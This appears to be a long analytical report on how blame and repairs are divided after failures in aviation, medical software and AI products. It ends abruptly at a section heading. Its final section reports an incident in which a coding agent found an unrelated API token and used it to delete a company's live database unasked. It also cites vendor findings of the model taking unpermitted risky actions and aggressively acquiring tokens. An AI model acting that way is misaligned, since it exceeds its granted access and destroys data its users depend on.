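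Investigators traced the false readings to a Northrop Grumman unit, one of three on the aircraft that supply measurements to the flight computers. The unit had apparently labelled some altitude data as angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers received brief readings of about 50 degrees when the true angle was about 2. An angle that large would mean the wing was about to lose lift, and the usual response is to lower the nose.

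Airbus had planned for occasional bad readings. When one unit's reading suddenly differed from the others, the flight computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second false reading arrived just as that period ended, the computers could accept it. So the component was faulty, and the integrator's protection against such faults also had a gap.

Investigators never found out what had made the unit mislabel its data. They considered software errors, hardware faults, electromagnetic interference and cosmic rays, but tests of the unit didn't reproduce the failure. They knew of only three such events in more than 128 million hours of operation, or one in about 43 million hours. At that rate, a laboratory running 100 units day and night would see one every 49 years on average.

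About a week after the accident, Airbus sent airlines a new procedure for shutting off a malfunctioning unit. It later rewrote the flight-control software so that a repeated false reading could no longer push the nose down. Passengers sued both companies, and under the component-parts rule Northrop Grumman's liability would depend largely on whether its unit was defective, but Airbus could repair the software without settling that question.

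This worked only because the integrator could build a safeguard that covered every likely cause of the false readings. The safeguard protected aircraft with the new Airbus software, but it didn't fix the unit. Another product using the same unit would have needed its own safeguard.

### Ethiopian 302: three agencies, three publications

The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness with far worse results. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when it calculated that the angle of attack was too high, and it relied on one sensor even though the aircraft had two. In October 2018 a false reading led MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight, which crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board.

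Boeing then reminded pilots of an existing procedure that would stop the movement and stressed that an earlier Lion Air crew had dealt with the same fault. Rusdi Kirana, the airline's co-founder, accused Boeing of shifting the blame and threatened to cancel its orders. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December the FAA estimated internally that, without the fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board.

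Relying on pilots to contain the fault therefore left it in place for the four months between the two crashes. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide within days of the second crash. In November 2020 the FAA approved software that compares both sensors, acts only once per event and lets pilots overpower it.

Ethiopia published its final report more than two years after that repair, and the agencies still disagreed:

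| Agency | Why the sensor gave false readings | What it concluded about the crew | Where it published its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia's investigation bureau | Electrical faults that began in production | MCAS made the aircraft impossible to control | Its final report, December 2022 |
| NTSB | Something struck the sensor, most likely a bird | The crew could have recovered by following existing procedures | Its own website, December 2022 and January 2023 |
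| BEA, the French investigation agency | Its main criticism concerned the crew | The report should have examined the crew's actions more fully | Its own website, January 2023 |

The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but objected that Ethiopia's bureau had left out the crew's role and ignored evidence of an impact. Annex 13 provides for appending such comments to the report, but the bureau didn't append the NTSB's final comments and linked to an outdated version instead. Someone who read only the official report could miss much of the disagreement.

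None of the agencies was entirely detached from the companies involved. Ethiopia's government owned the airline, and the American representative had Boeing as an adviser. France, whose BEA had read out the recorders, had an interest because a French company co-owned the engine maker. These connections make it more important to publish every agency's reasoning, though they don't show that anyone was wrong.

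The disagreement about the sensor mattered less for MCAS, because the new software guards against a false reading from one sensor whether a bird or bad wiring caused it. It mattered more for the sensors themselves, because other aircraft would need inspections if the cause was a production fault but not if it was a bird strike. A repair that works without agreement on the cause can still leave no company responsible for fixing a second fault, if there is one.

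### Air France 447: the airline against the manufacturer

An Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing 228 people. Searchers took two years to recover its flight recorders. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found that the crew had then mishandled it and put it into a stall.

Within three months of the crash, European regulators ordered airlines to replace most sensors of the type involved with a competitor's product, without waiting for the recorders. Automatic messages from the aircraft had shown that its speed readings disagreed, and other A330s had had similar problems.

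The legal dispute has lasted much longer. Airbus and Air France both blamed the pilots and denied criminal liability, but at trial they also disagreed bitterly with each other over the cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Prosecutors accused the companies of failures including poor training and inadequate follow-up of earlier sensor faults. In 2023 a court acquitted both because it could not establish that their mistakes had caused the crash.

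An appeals court reversed that decision in May 2026. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum €225,000. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, criticised the earlier court for overlooking the chain of causes that had led to the pilots' actions. She also thought the crash could have been avoided if each company had understood how serious the sensor problem was, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

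The judges gave more weight to the companies' decisions than the BEA had, so keeping investigations away from courts doesn't guarantee a broader account of the causes. But the verdict came 17 years after the crash, and analysts told Reuters it was unlikely to change regulators' views. Each company's fine amounted to a few minutes of its revenue.

### Repairs that came before an agreed cause

In all four cases, airlines had to adopt at least one important safeguard before investigators published their final report:

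| Accident | Early safeguard | Final report | What remained in dispute or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAir 427, 1994 | Redesigned valve ordered in 1997 | 1999 | Whether a valve jam or a pilot moved the rudder |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | New procedure for pilots within weeks | 2011 | Why the data unit failed |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Replacement sensors ordered within three months | 2012 | How far the airline and Airbus were responsible |
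| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | Aircraft grounded within days, new software in 2020 | 2022 | Why the sensor failed, and whether the crew could have recovered |

These accidents are famous, so they probably prompted faster action than a minor incident would. The table also leaves out the delay before each accident, when warnings about rudders, speed sensors and MCAS had not led to an adequate fix. Still, the pattern differs from the Takata recalls, where disputes over the cause repeatedly limited how many cars got new airbags. An aviation regulator can order a precaution against a plausible cause, and airlines must comply even if the manufacturer disputes the reasoning.

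### What the method depends on

Some of this requires a government. Only a state can force an unwilling company to surrender evidence, bar it from testing the wreckage alone, or ground a fleet. The agency also has to be competent and willing to publish.

By early August 2026, investigators had still not produced a full report on the crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 260 people in June 2025, according to *Indien* (2026). A central question is why the switches that supply fuel to both engines moved to "cutoff" just after take-off. In July the government told parliament that tests of a fuel switch had found nothing abnormal. *Air India Crash* (2026) reported that the switch was from the aircraft that crashed, while The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) reported that it was one a pilot had reported on another flight in February. The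 difference matters because a sound switch on one aircraft is little evidence about the switch on another.

The Indian investigators also relied on the companies whose products were under suspicion. A manufacturer's facility in Seattle was examining the module that contains the engine controls, and GE Aerospace had submitted its own analysis of the engines, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Jet Engine Manufacturer GE Aerospace Submits AI-171 Engines' Analysis To AAIB* (2026). An investigation under state control still needs the makers' laboratories, but that control determines who watches the tests and who owns the results.

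Airline crashes are also rare enough for an agency to spend years on one. The NTSB could not give all of its roughly 2,500 cases a year the attention it gave flight 427, and many end in a short brief. If there were far more accidents, it would have to choose which to investigate closely and might miss patterns visible only across many minor failures. Because the industry has few manufacturers, Boeing knows it will be a party to future investigations, so losing the NTSB's trust would hurt it more than it would hurt a small supplier that expects to be involved only once.

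Recorders help most when someone has decided in advance what they should store. The recorder on flight 427 survived but lacked the most important measurement, so the NTSB asked for recorders that store more data. After Qantas 72, investigators had good recordings and an intact aircraft, but they couldn't explain the data unit's fault because nobody had recorded what happened inside the unit. Investigators of AI incidents could face the same problem if a product's logs contain a model's answers but not the version or instructions that produced them.

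Other parts of the method need no public authority. Companies could agree by contract to sign a joint statement of facts, keep lawyers out of the technical work, publish their rival analyses together and let an outsider decide which tests to run. But a company could break the agreement once the evidence suggested it was at fault, and the other side would then have to sue to enforce it.

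## What happens when medical software makers blame hospitals?

When a medical device or program harms a patient, usually no agency takes charge of the evidence as air accident investigators do. The hospital reviews what its staff did, the maker reviews its product, and each needs facts that the other holds. The maker can hear from every hospital that uses the product. A hospital sees only its own patients, so if it suspects the product, it often has to take the maker's word about whether anyone else has had the same problem.

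### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of its Therac-25 radiotherapy machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and government records.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, and this beam passed through a target and a filter before it reached the patient. If the strong beam came on when those parts were not in place, it could kill the patient. The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits to prevent this, but AECL relied mostly on software to prevent it on the Therac-25.

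After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers told him three days later that it couldn't. After the second, in Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch but couldn't reproduce the failure. It changed the switch mechanism and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Its warning letter to American users didn't mention that a patient had been hurt.

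A hospital in Yakima, Washington, then asked AECL about a patient with striped burns. In February 1986 AECL replied that no malfunction or operator error could have caused them, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. The hospital attributed the burns to an unknown cause, partly because its staff believed AECL's claim about the improved switch. AECL had not blamed the hospital, but by ruling out both causes it left the hospital with nothing to investigate.

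The next month, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the mistake within seconds and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, along with a reading that showed too little radiation. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue, as she usually did. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months after the accident.

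Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the error. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL staff told him they knew of no other overdoses. Leveson and Turner find this odd, since AECL certainly knew about the Ontario accident. The engineers suggested an electrical problem in the building, but an independent firm ruled that out, and the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

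Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually found that the error appeared only when she edited the prescription quickly. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any change made during that time. The machine therefore moved the turntable into the position for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the error until Hager told him to type faster.

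AECL's first result was what engineers call "no fault found", when a product that failed in use passes the maker's tests. Explaining the accident required both AECL's knowledge of the machine and its code and the hospital's knowledge of how an experienced operator used the keyboard. But AECL's assurance that overdoses were impossible gave the hospital little reason to keep looking.

AECL may not have been lying when it reassured hospitals. The patient in Georgia had sued in November 1985, but the employees who answered hospitals' questions may not have known what their colleagues knew. Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, noted that AECL had no mechanism for following up suspected accidents. Either way, each hospital believed that its injured patient was the only one.

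AECL's first warning after the Tyler accidents told hospitals to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the contacts. The FDA made the company send another letter because the first hadn't described the defect or the danger. Hospitals were also telling each other about the fault. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, heard about it and checked his older Therac-20, which tended to blow fuses whenever a new class of students used it. He found that the students' unusual editing triggered the same software error. The machine's separate circuits had kept the error from causing harm, and the FDA told other Therac-20 users about it.

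The hospitals also formed a users' group. At its first meeting, in August 1986, members complained that AECL gave them incomplete information, and AECL's representative replied that the company didn't want to spread rumours. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own safety device. AECL called it redundant, but the other users disagreed.

In January 1987, a different software error caused a second overdose in Yakima, and the patient died that April. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the overdose, but AECL hadn't installed them yet. In February, 20 months after the first overdose, the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. In March, the users, AECL and the regulators met and agreed on the repairs in a day, according to a Canadian official. AECL later adopted three hardware changes that the users had asked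 for, although it refused to show them the source code. The final repairs included a circuit that shut off a dangerous beam after one pulse, whatever the software did.

Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the problems and forced AECL to respond. But few products have a users' group of hospital physicists who can measure a radiation dose themselves. The hospitals also needed the regulators, who could reject AECL's repair plans until the plans covered more than the latest error.

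### Panama: a fault in the program and a missing check

The radiotherapy overdoses at Panama's National Oncology Institute came from a planning program that calculated how long to treat each patient. Its supplier was Multidata Systems International, an American company with fewer than 15 employees. Doctors protect healthy tissue with metal blocks, and the program accepted up to four. In August 2000, after a doctor asked for a fifth, the hospital's physicists found they could trace the outline of several blocks as if tracing a single block.

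The Panamanian government invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to investigate. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes tests that showed how the shortcut failed. The physicists traced the inner edges of the blocks in one loop and then the outer edges in another. The program calculated the right treatment time when the two loops ran in opposite directions. When they ran in the same direction, it calculated about double that time but showed the same correct-looking diagram and no warning.

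Multidata's manual allowed four blocks but did not explain how to trace them. A different section stated that the calculation gave the same result whether an outline was traced clockwise or anticlockwise. That may have been true of a single block, but a physicist who read it had no reason to suspect that direction could matter.

The hospital had no routine for checking the program's results. In November 2000 its doctors noticed that some patients had unusually long-lasting diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists checked the charts but assumed that the computer's calculations were right, and found the error only in March 2001, after the hospital had overexposed 28 patients. A calculation by hand would have revealed it on the first day. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (Borrás, 2006) reports that 23 of the 28 had died by September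 2005, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation.

Multidata argued that the program had calculated the correct dose for the data it received, and that the staff would have noticed the unexpected result if they had checked. The physicists admitted that they hadn't always checked, according to *Why software quality matters* (2004). The manual made verification the user's responsibility. But a program that rejects an impossible shape protects patients at every hospital that uses it, including those where staff don't check. The FDA listed both the missing check and the way the software interpreted the blocks among the contributing factors.

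The Panamanian authorities mostly punished the staff. According to AuntMinnie's *Panama to review employee sanctions following nuclear accident* (2001), the health ministry sanctioned 12 employees in August 2001, and patients and doctors complained that it was targeting individuals for what were mainly procedural failures. Prosecutors charged three physicists with second-degree murder. According to Channel Insider, a prosecutor said they could be responsible for "introducing changes into the software", although the physicists had changed only how they entered the data.

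In November 2004 a court sentenced two of the physicists to four years in prison and barred them from their profession for seven years. It acquitted the third. La Estrella de Panamá's *The low cost of lives* later reported that a judge had replaced the prison terms with fines. It also reported that the third physicist had been convicted, which conflicts with the earlier reports unless a higher court had reversed the acquittal.

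In May 2003 the FDA obtained a court order that stopped Multidata from making and distributing radiotherapy devices in the United States. The victims' attempts to sue the company there had failed by early 2004.

Disclosure worked better in Panama than with the Therac-25. The hospital brought in experts from a cancer centre in Texas, who reproduced the error in April and reported it to Multidata. The hospital told Panama's radiation regulator in mid-May, and the IAEA alerted other countries about a week later. The NRC's *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001) then passed the warning to American users before the investigation was complete. The IAEA's experts left questions of responsibility out of their report, as air accident investigators do, and could describe the faults of both the program and the hospital.

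The prosecutions came after this exchange, but they may have discouraged later ones. The hospital's physicists had found and reported the error, and anyone in their position who followed the trial would have learned that reporting an error can lead to a murder charge.

### QRISK2: a correct formula in the wrong records system

Doctors and academics in Britain developed QRISK2, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. General practitioners (GPs) use the result when deciding whether to prescribe statins. A company called TPP built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its records system for GPs, and the calculator could fill in a patient's details automatically.

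SystmOne and QRISK2 used different sets of codes for diagnoses and other medical facts, so TPP had to translate one into the other. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* explains that TPP left out some codes and matched others wrongly. The calculator could therefore miss or misread a relevant part of a patient's history. A letter to GPs, published by the GP magazine Pulse, warned that scores since 2009 might be wrong. A GP who cleared the form and typed in the details by hand would have got the right score, as would anyone using the calculator on QRISK's website.

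TPP identified the errors in April 2016 and reported them to the public body responsible for health service computing. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, learned of them on 26 April and wrote to GPs on 11 May, according to Management in Practice. Pulse had already reported the errors by then. TPP disabled the calculator at the MHRA's direction, and GPs used the website instead. TPP then corrected the code translations with help from the two public bodies and gave GPs a template for reviewing the affected patients. The MHRA judged the overall risk to patients to be low.

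The regulator attributed the problem to "the interaction between QRisk2 and TPP", but the formula was sound. TPP, the integrator, had made the mistake, and it didn't blame the formula's developers or the doctors. It did point out that it presented the calculator as "an advisory tool", though one doctor told Pulse, "It's the tool we've been told to use." TPP's point resembles Multidata's position that users had to verify the results, and it has the same weakness. A GP could have found the error only by entering a patient's whole history again, which is the work the built-in calculator was meant to save.

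TPP could have caught the error before release by running the same patients through its own calculator and the one on the website. This check is possible only if outsiders can use a correct version. The error could still last for up to seven years because a wrong score looks as plausible as a right one, and a heart attack years later doesn't show that the calculator was wrong.

The repair also left work for the deployers, since GPs had to review up to 270,000 patients, although most needed only a records check. The episode had some influence on another company, Ardens, whose *QRISK3 calculator* cites it as a reason for caution in deciding whether to build a calculator for the formula's successor.

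### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, provided its customers with a model that predicted which patients would develop sepsis. Epic built the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but outsiders had no public version to test.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The study counted a patient as flagged if the score ever reached 6 before sepsis began. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

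| | Model flagged the patient | Model did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already treated many of the patients it flagged correctly. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

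Epic replied that the study used a hypothetical setup and left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before relying on the model. This is partly fair, because a hospital can raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms or lower it to catch more cases. But Wong and colleagues also reported a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 to its customers, while the Michigan study found 0.63. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients might improve that figure.

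Some of the gap may have come from different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins. The news site STAT reported in 2021 that the model used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a rising score may only reflect the doctor's own judgement.

Later research gave each side some support. In a randomised trial at an emergency department in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for about half of the patients it flagged. Those patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, and the others after 3 hours. How a hospital uses the model therefore matters, as Epic had argued, and a weak model can still be useful if staff act on its alerts. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the model's accuracy varied considerably among nine hospitals in one network.

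*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated the original model at Michigan. The model scored 0.87 on the same measure when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, but 0.62 when the researchers counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It scored 0.53 on predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, which is an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. Retuning a threshold would not have given doctors much earlier warning.

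STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had released a revised model that year. The new model used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The first two changes corrected the model for every customer. The training advice acknowledges that hospitals differ, but it also turns Epic's defence into a condition of use, so a hospital that skips the training will find it harder to blame the model.

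### Contracts that kept faults private

Many hospitals have had less freedom to discuss their software than the Michigan researchers, who could publish what they found. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described contracts that made hospitals and doctors liable for harm to patients even if the software was at fault. The software makers justified this by arguing that a clinician is a "learned intermediary", a trained professional who stands between the product and the patient and should catch the software's mistakes. AI model providers' standard terms also leave most of the losses with customers.

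That argument works for an absurd dose that appears on the screen. It is much weaker for the QRISK2 error, because the scores looked normal and doctors couldn't see how the software translated the codes. A hold-harmless clause makes the hospital or doctor pay in either case.

Koppel and Kreda also described non-disclosure clauses that stopped hospitals from telling each other about faults. Critics call these gag clauses. Under such clauses, members of the Therac-25 users' group could have breached their contracts by discussing faults with each other, and Borger might never have heard about the error that his machine also had.

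Their article was a short commentary, so it couldn't show how common either clause was. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between American health systems and major medical records companies, and found that all but one could keep large amounts of information about the software from the public. Makers had some legitimate reasons for confidentiality, such as protecting their designs from competitors, but the clauses often covered much more than that.

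Congress restricted gag clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act (2016), and the detailed federal rule took effect in 2020. The rule covers companies with federally certified records software, which hospitals need to avoid lower Medicare payments. These companies cannot stop customers from discussing the software's usability, its security or their experience with it. The rule protects hazard reports even more strongly when they go to government agencies or patient safety organisations. Companies can still restrict some discussion of parts that users don't see, so a hospital can publish how often a model's alerts are wrong but perhaps not the formula behind them.

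The Michigan study appeared about a year after the rule took effect, but researchers had also criticised hospital software before then, so the timing is weak evidence that the rule led to the study. Hospitals can now speak more freely about faults in their software, but the rule did not change hold-harmless clauses, so they may still have to pay for the harm.

### Reporting a fault without admitting it

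The hospitals that used the Therac-25 had no legal duty to tell the FDA about the overdoses, because American law then required reports only from manufacturers and importers. Leveson and Turner note that in 1989 government auditors told Congress the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving devices in hospitals. Congress extended the reporting requirement to hospitals in 1990.

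The FDA's reporting rule tries to separate reporting from blame. A report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused the event, and whoever submits it may deny that they did. A maker can therefore report a death while insisting that the hospital misused its product. Hospitals have more protection than makers:

| Who reports | What they report | Whether a court can use the report |
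|---|---|---|
| Maker, to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Sometimes, for example to show what the maker knew, but the report is not in itself an admission |
| Hospital, to the FDA or the maker | Deaths and serious injuries, within ten working days | Not in a private lawsuit, unless the hospital knew the report was false |
| Hospital, to a patient safety organisation | Whatever it chooses | Generally no |

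Congress passed a law in 2005 that created patient safety organisations. A hospital can send its analysis of an accident to one of these organisations, which looks for patterns across its members and advises them. Courts generally can't order anyone to hand over the analysis. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other original documents, so a hospital can't hide the facts of an accident by sending them to a patient safety organisation.

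The law lets a hospital write down why something went wrong with less fear that the analysis will be used in court, which the rule on later repairs does not do. But it protects health-care providers, not software companies, so a company's own root cause analysis usually gets no such protection, even though only the company can examine the code. A hospital may also share its analysis with the patient safety organisation and tell the software maker very little.

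### Did these protections increase reporting?

The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year, most of them from makers. The growth could reflect more devices, stricter enforcement or better record-keeping. The no-admission rule applies to everyone who reports, so there is no unprotected group for comparison.

Hospitals are a better test, because the law keeps their reports out of private lawsuits. In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals after problems with two types of surgical device. It found that some had failed to report deaths or serious injuries as the law required, and concluded that these hospitals probably weren't unusual. Staff often had no training in the duty to report or didn't know about it, and legal protection can't encourage people to file reports they don't know are required.

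The evidence on patient safety organisations is more encouraging but also indirect. The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with one, and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. The inspector general also estimated that hospitals' own systems recorded about 14% of harm to Medicare patients in 2008, just before the rules for patient safety organisations took effect, and about half in 2018. That increase fits the idea that protection encourages reporting. However, the 2018 estimate counted other monitoring systems as well as staff reports, hospitals had changed in many other ways, and neither estimate singled out software. The national database meant to combine what the organisations learn published its first results only in 2019.

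Even the reports that reach the FDA can be late or misclassified. *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. Only 71% had clearly arrived within 30 days, and 9% had taken more than six months. Lalani and colleagues (2021) estimated that manufacturers had classified about 23% of reports describing a patient's death as something else, such as an injury or malfunction, so a search for reports classified as deaths would miss them.

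There is even less evidence about AI devices. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports for 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports. *More than Algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Most concerned the data going into the device, such as a poor scan. Only 7% concerned the way people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to harm a patient. The true share of use problems may be higher, because makers write most device reports and see little of what happens at the bedside.

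Much hospital software doesn't appear in these figures. The Cures Act took most electronic records software out of the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers generally don't have to report failures to the FDA. Whether a prediction tool counts as a device can depend on whether a doctor can check the basis for its predictions.

A reporting system also needs somebody to notice the event. The Tyler patient cried out in pain, but a patient whom a sepsis model misses looks like any other whose illness doctors caught late. The Michigan researchers found 1,709 missed cases only because they compared the model's scores with every patient's records, and none of the reporting rules requires a hospital or a maker to do that.

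## Who has blamed whom when AI products failed?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and change files. When an agent deletes a company's live database, the failure usually becomes obvious within hours, unlike a missed case of sepsis. Several failures of agents and other AI products in 2025 and 2026 led to public disputes, in which the companies gave their own accounts and sometimes announced fixes.

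### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using the coding agent in Cursor, an AI coding tool from Anysphere, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was the model provider, Anysphere the integrator and PocketOS the deployer. Railway, a hosting company, stored PocketOS's database and ran a service that the agent could reach.

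The main account comes from the customer. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described these steps in a post on X the next day:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when a login credential didn't match.
2. It looked for another credential and found an API token, a digital key that lets one program give orders to another. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and kept it in a file unrelated to the task.
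3. The agent used the token to order Railway to delete a storage volume, which held the live database.
4. Railway's system obeyed at once, and the backups disappeared too.

The nine-second deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the weekend helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

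Crane complained in his post that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway kept separate copies at another site in case of disasters, but PocketOS didn't know about them, and Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane agreed that Cooper had acted "the moment he found out", although Crane's first post had already quoted a reply from Cooper. If the 30 minutes is right, the recovery was a small part of the outage.

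Four days after the deletion, Railway confirmed the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab wrote for the company that the deletion order had arrived with a valid token and that Railway's system had carried it out immediately. But Railway's records could show only the order, not what PocketOS had asked the agent to do. Abdelwahab also wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, presumably relying on Crane's account. PocketOS had the agent's instructions and settings, but Crane published only extracts. When Tom's Hardware covered the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), neither Anysphere nor Anthropic appeared to have addressed its part in the accident.

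### What the model, the tool, the host and the customer contributed

The model took a drastic step that nobody had requested, using a token it hadn't been given for the task. Anthropic already knew that Opus 4.6 sometimes behaved like this. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's findings of risky actions without permission and "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens". In one case, according to The American Bazaar, the model used someone else's token for GitHub, a service that stores code.

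That disclosure doesn't seem to have protected PocketOS. Crane argued that no vendor could tell him to buy a better model because he had used the best one on the market. But a more capable agent may also be better at finding credentials it wasn't given. Crane's stronger argument is that he used the model for its advertised purpose, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 4.6 as strong in software engineering and agentic tasks.

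A provider can probably make its models less prone to destructive behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, lists such behaviour in 40% to 48% of certain coding tests for Opus 4.6, compared with 18% to 25% for the newer Mythos Preview. The tests began with prepared text, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the accident, so the improvement wasn't a response to it.

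Crane accused Cursor of advertising safeguards that didn't work. By October 2025, Cursor had told users in its documentation that terminal commands needed approval by default, and that anyone who switched this off accepted the risk. It also warned that its list of pre-approved commands was not a security control. The deletion was a terminal command, so either somebody approved it, PocketOS had loosened the approval settings, or Cursor's check failed. Crane didn't say in his post which of these happened, and without knowing that, nobody can say how much of the accident was Cursor's fault. A failed check is plausible, because Crane cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged a "critical bug" in another safeguard in December 2025.

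Railway's design turned a bad command into an outage. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but the same command from a program took effect immediately. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, but acknowledged in the same statement that the AI had used an old route that lacked the delay.

The two companies disagreed about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Railway's ordinary tokens could be limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab didn't describe one limited to a single kind of task, such as managing web addresses. If PocketOS needed the token to manage its live service's web addresses, a token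 limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

The customer contributed by leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it. When critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. He accepted some blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." But he compared the missing safeguards to airbags a driver has paid for that turn out not to exist.

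| Part | Contribution to the accident | Company's response | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Anthropic) | Used a token from an unrelated file and deleted data without asking | No public statement that Tom's Hardware could find | None linked to the accident |
| Coding tool (Anysphere) | Ran the command, for reasons that depend on the unknown approval settings | No public statement that Tom's Hardware could find | New default checks on commands, with no stated link to the accident |
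| Hosting (Railway) | Deleted the volume at once and hid the backups | Published a technical account and admitted weaknesses | 48-hour delay for all volume deletions |
| Customer (PocketOS) | Kept a powerful token on a computer the agent could search | Admitted this mistake but mainly blamed its suppliers | None announced |

Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) noted that Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. He left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post. Railway, the company he accused most specifically, was also the one that explained itself. It had other reasons to respond, since it had data to return and a fault it could repair in days, but a specific accusation is also easier to answer than a general complaint that agents are unsafe.

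### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

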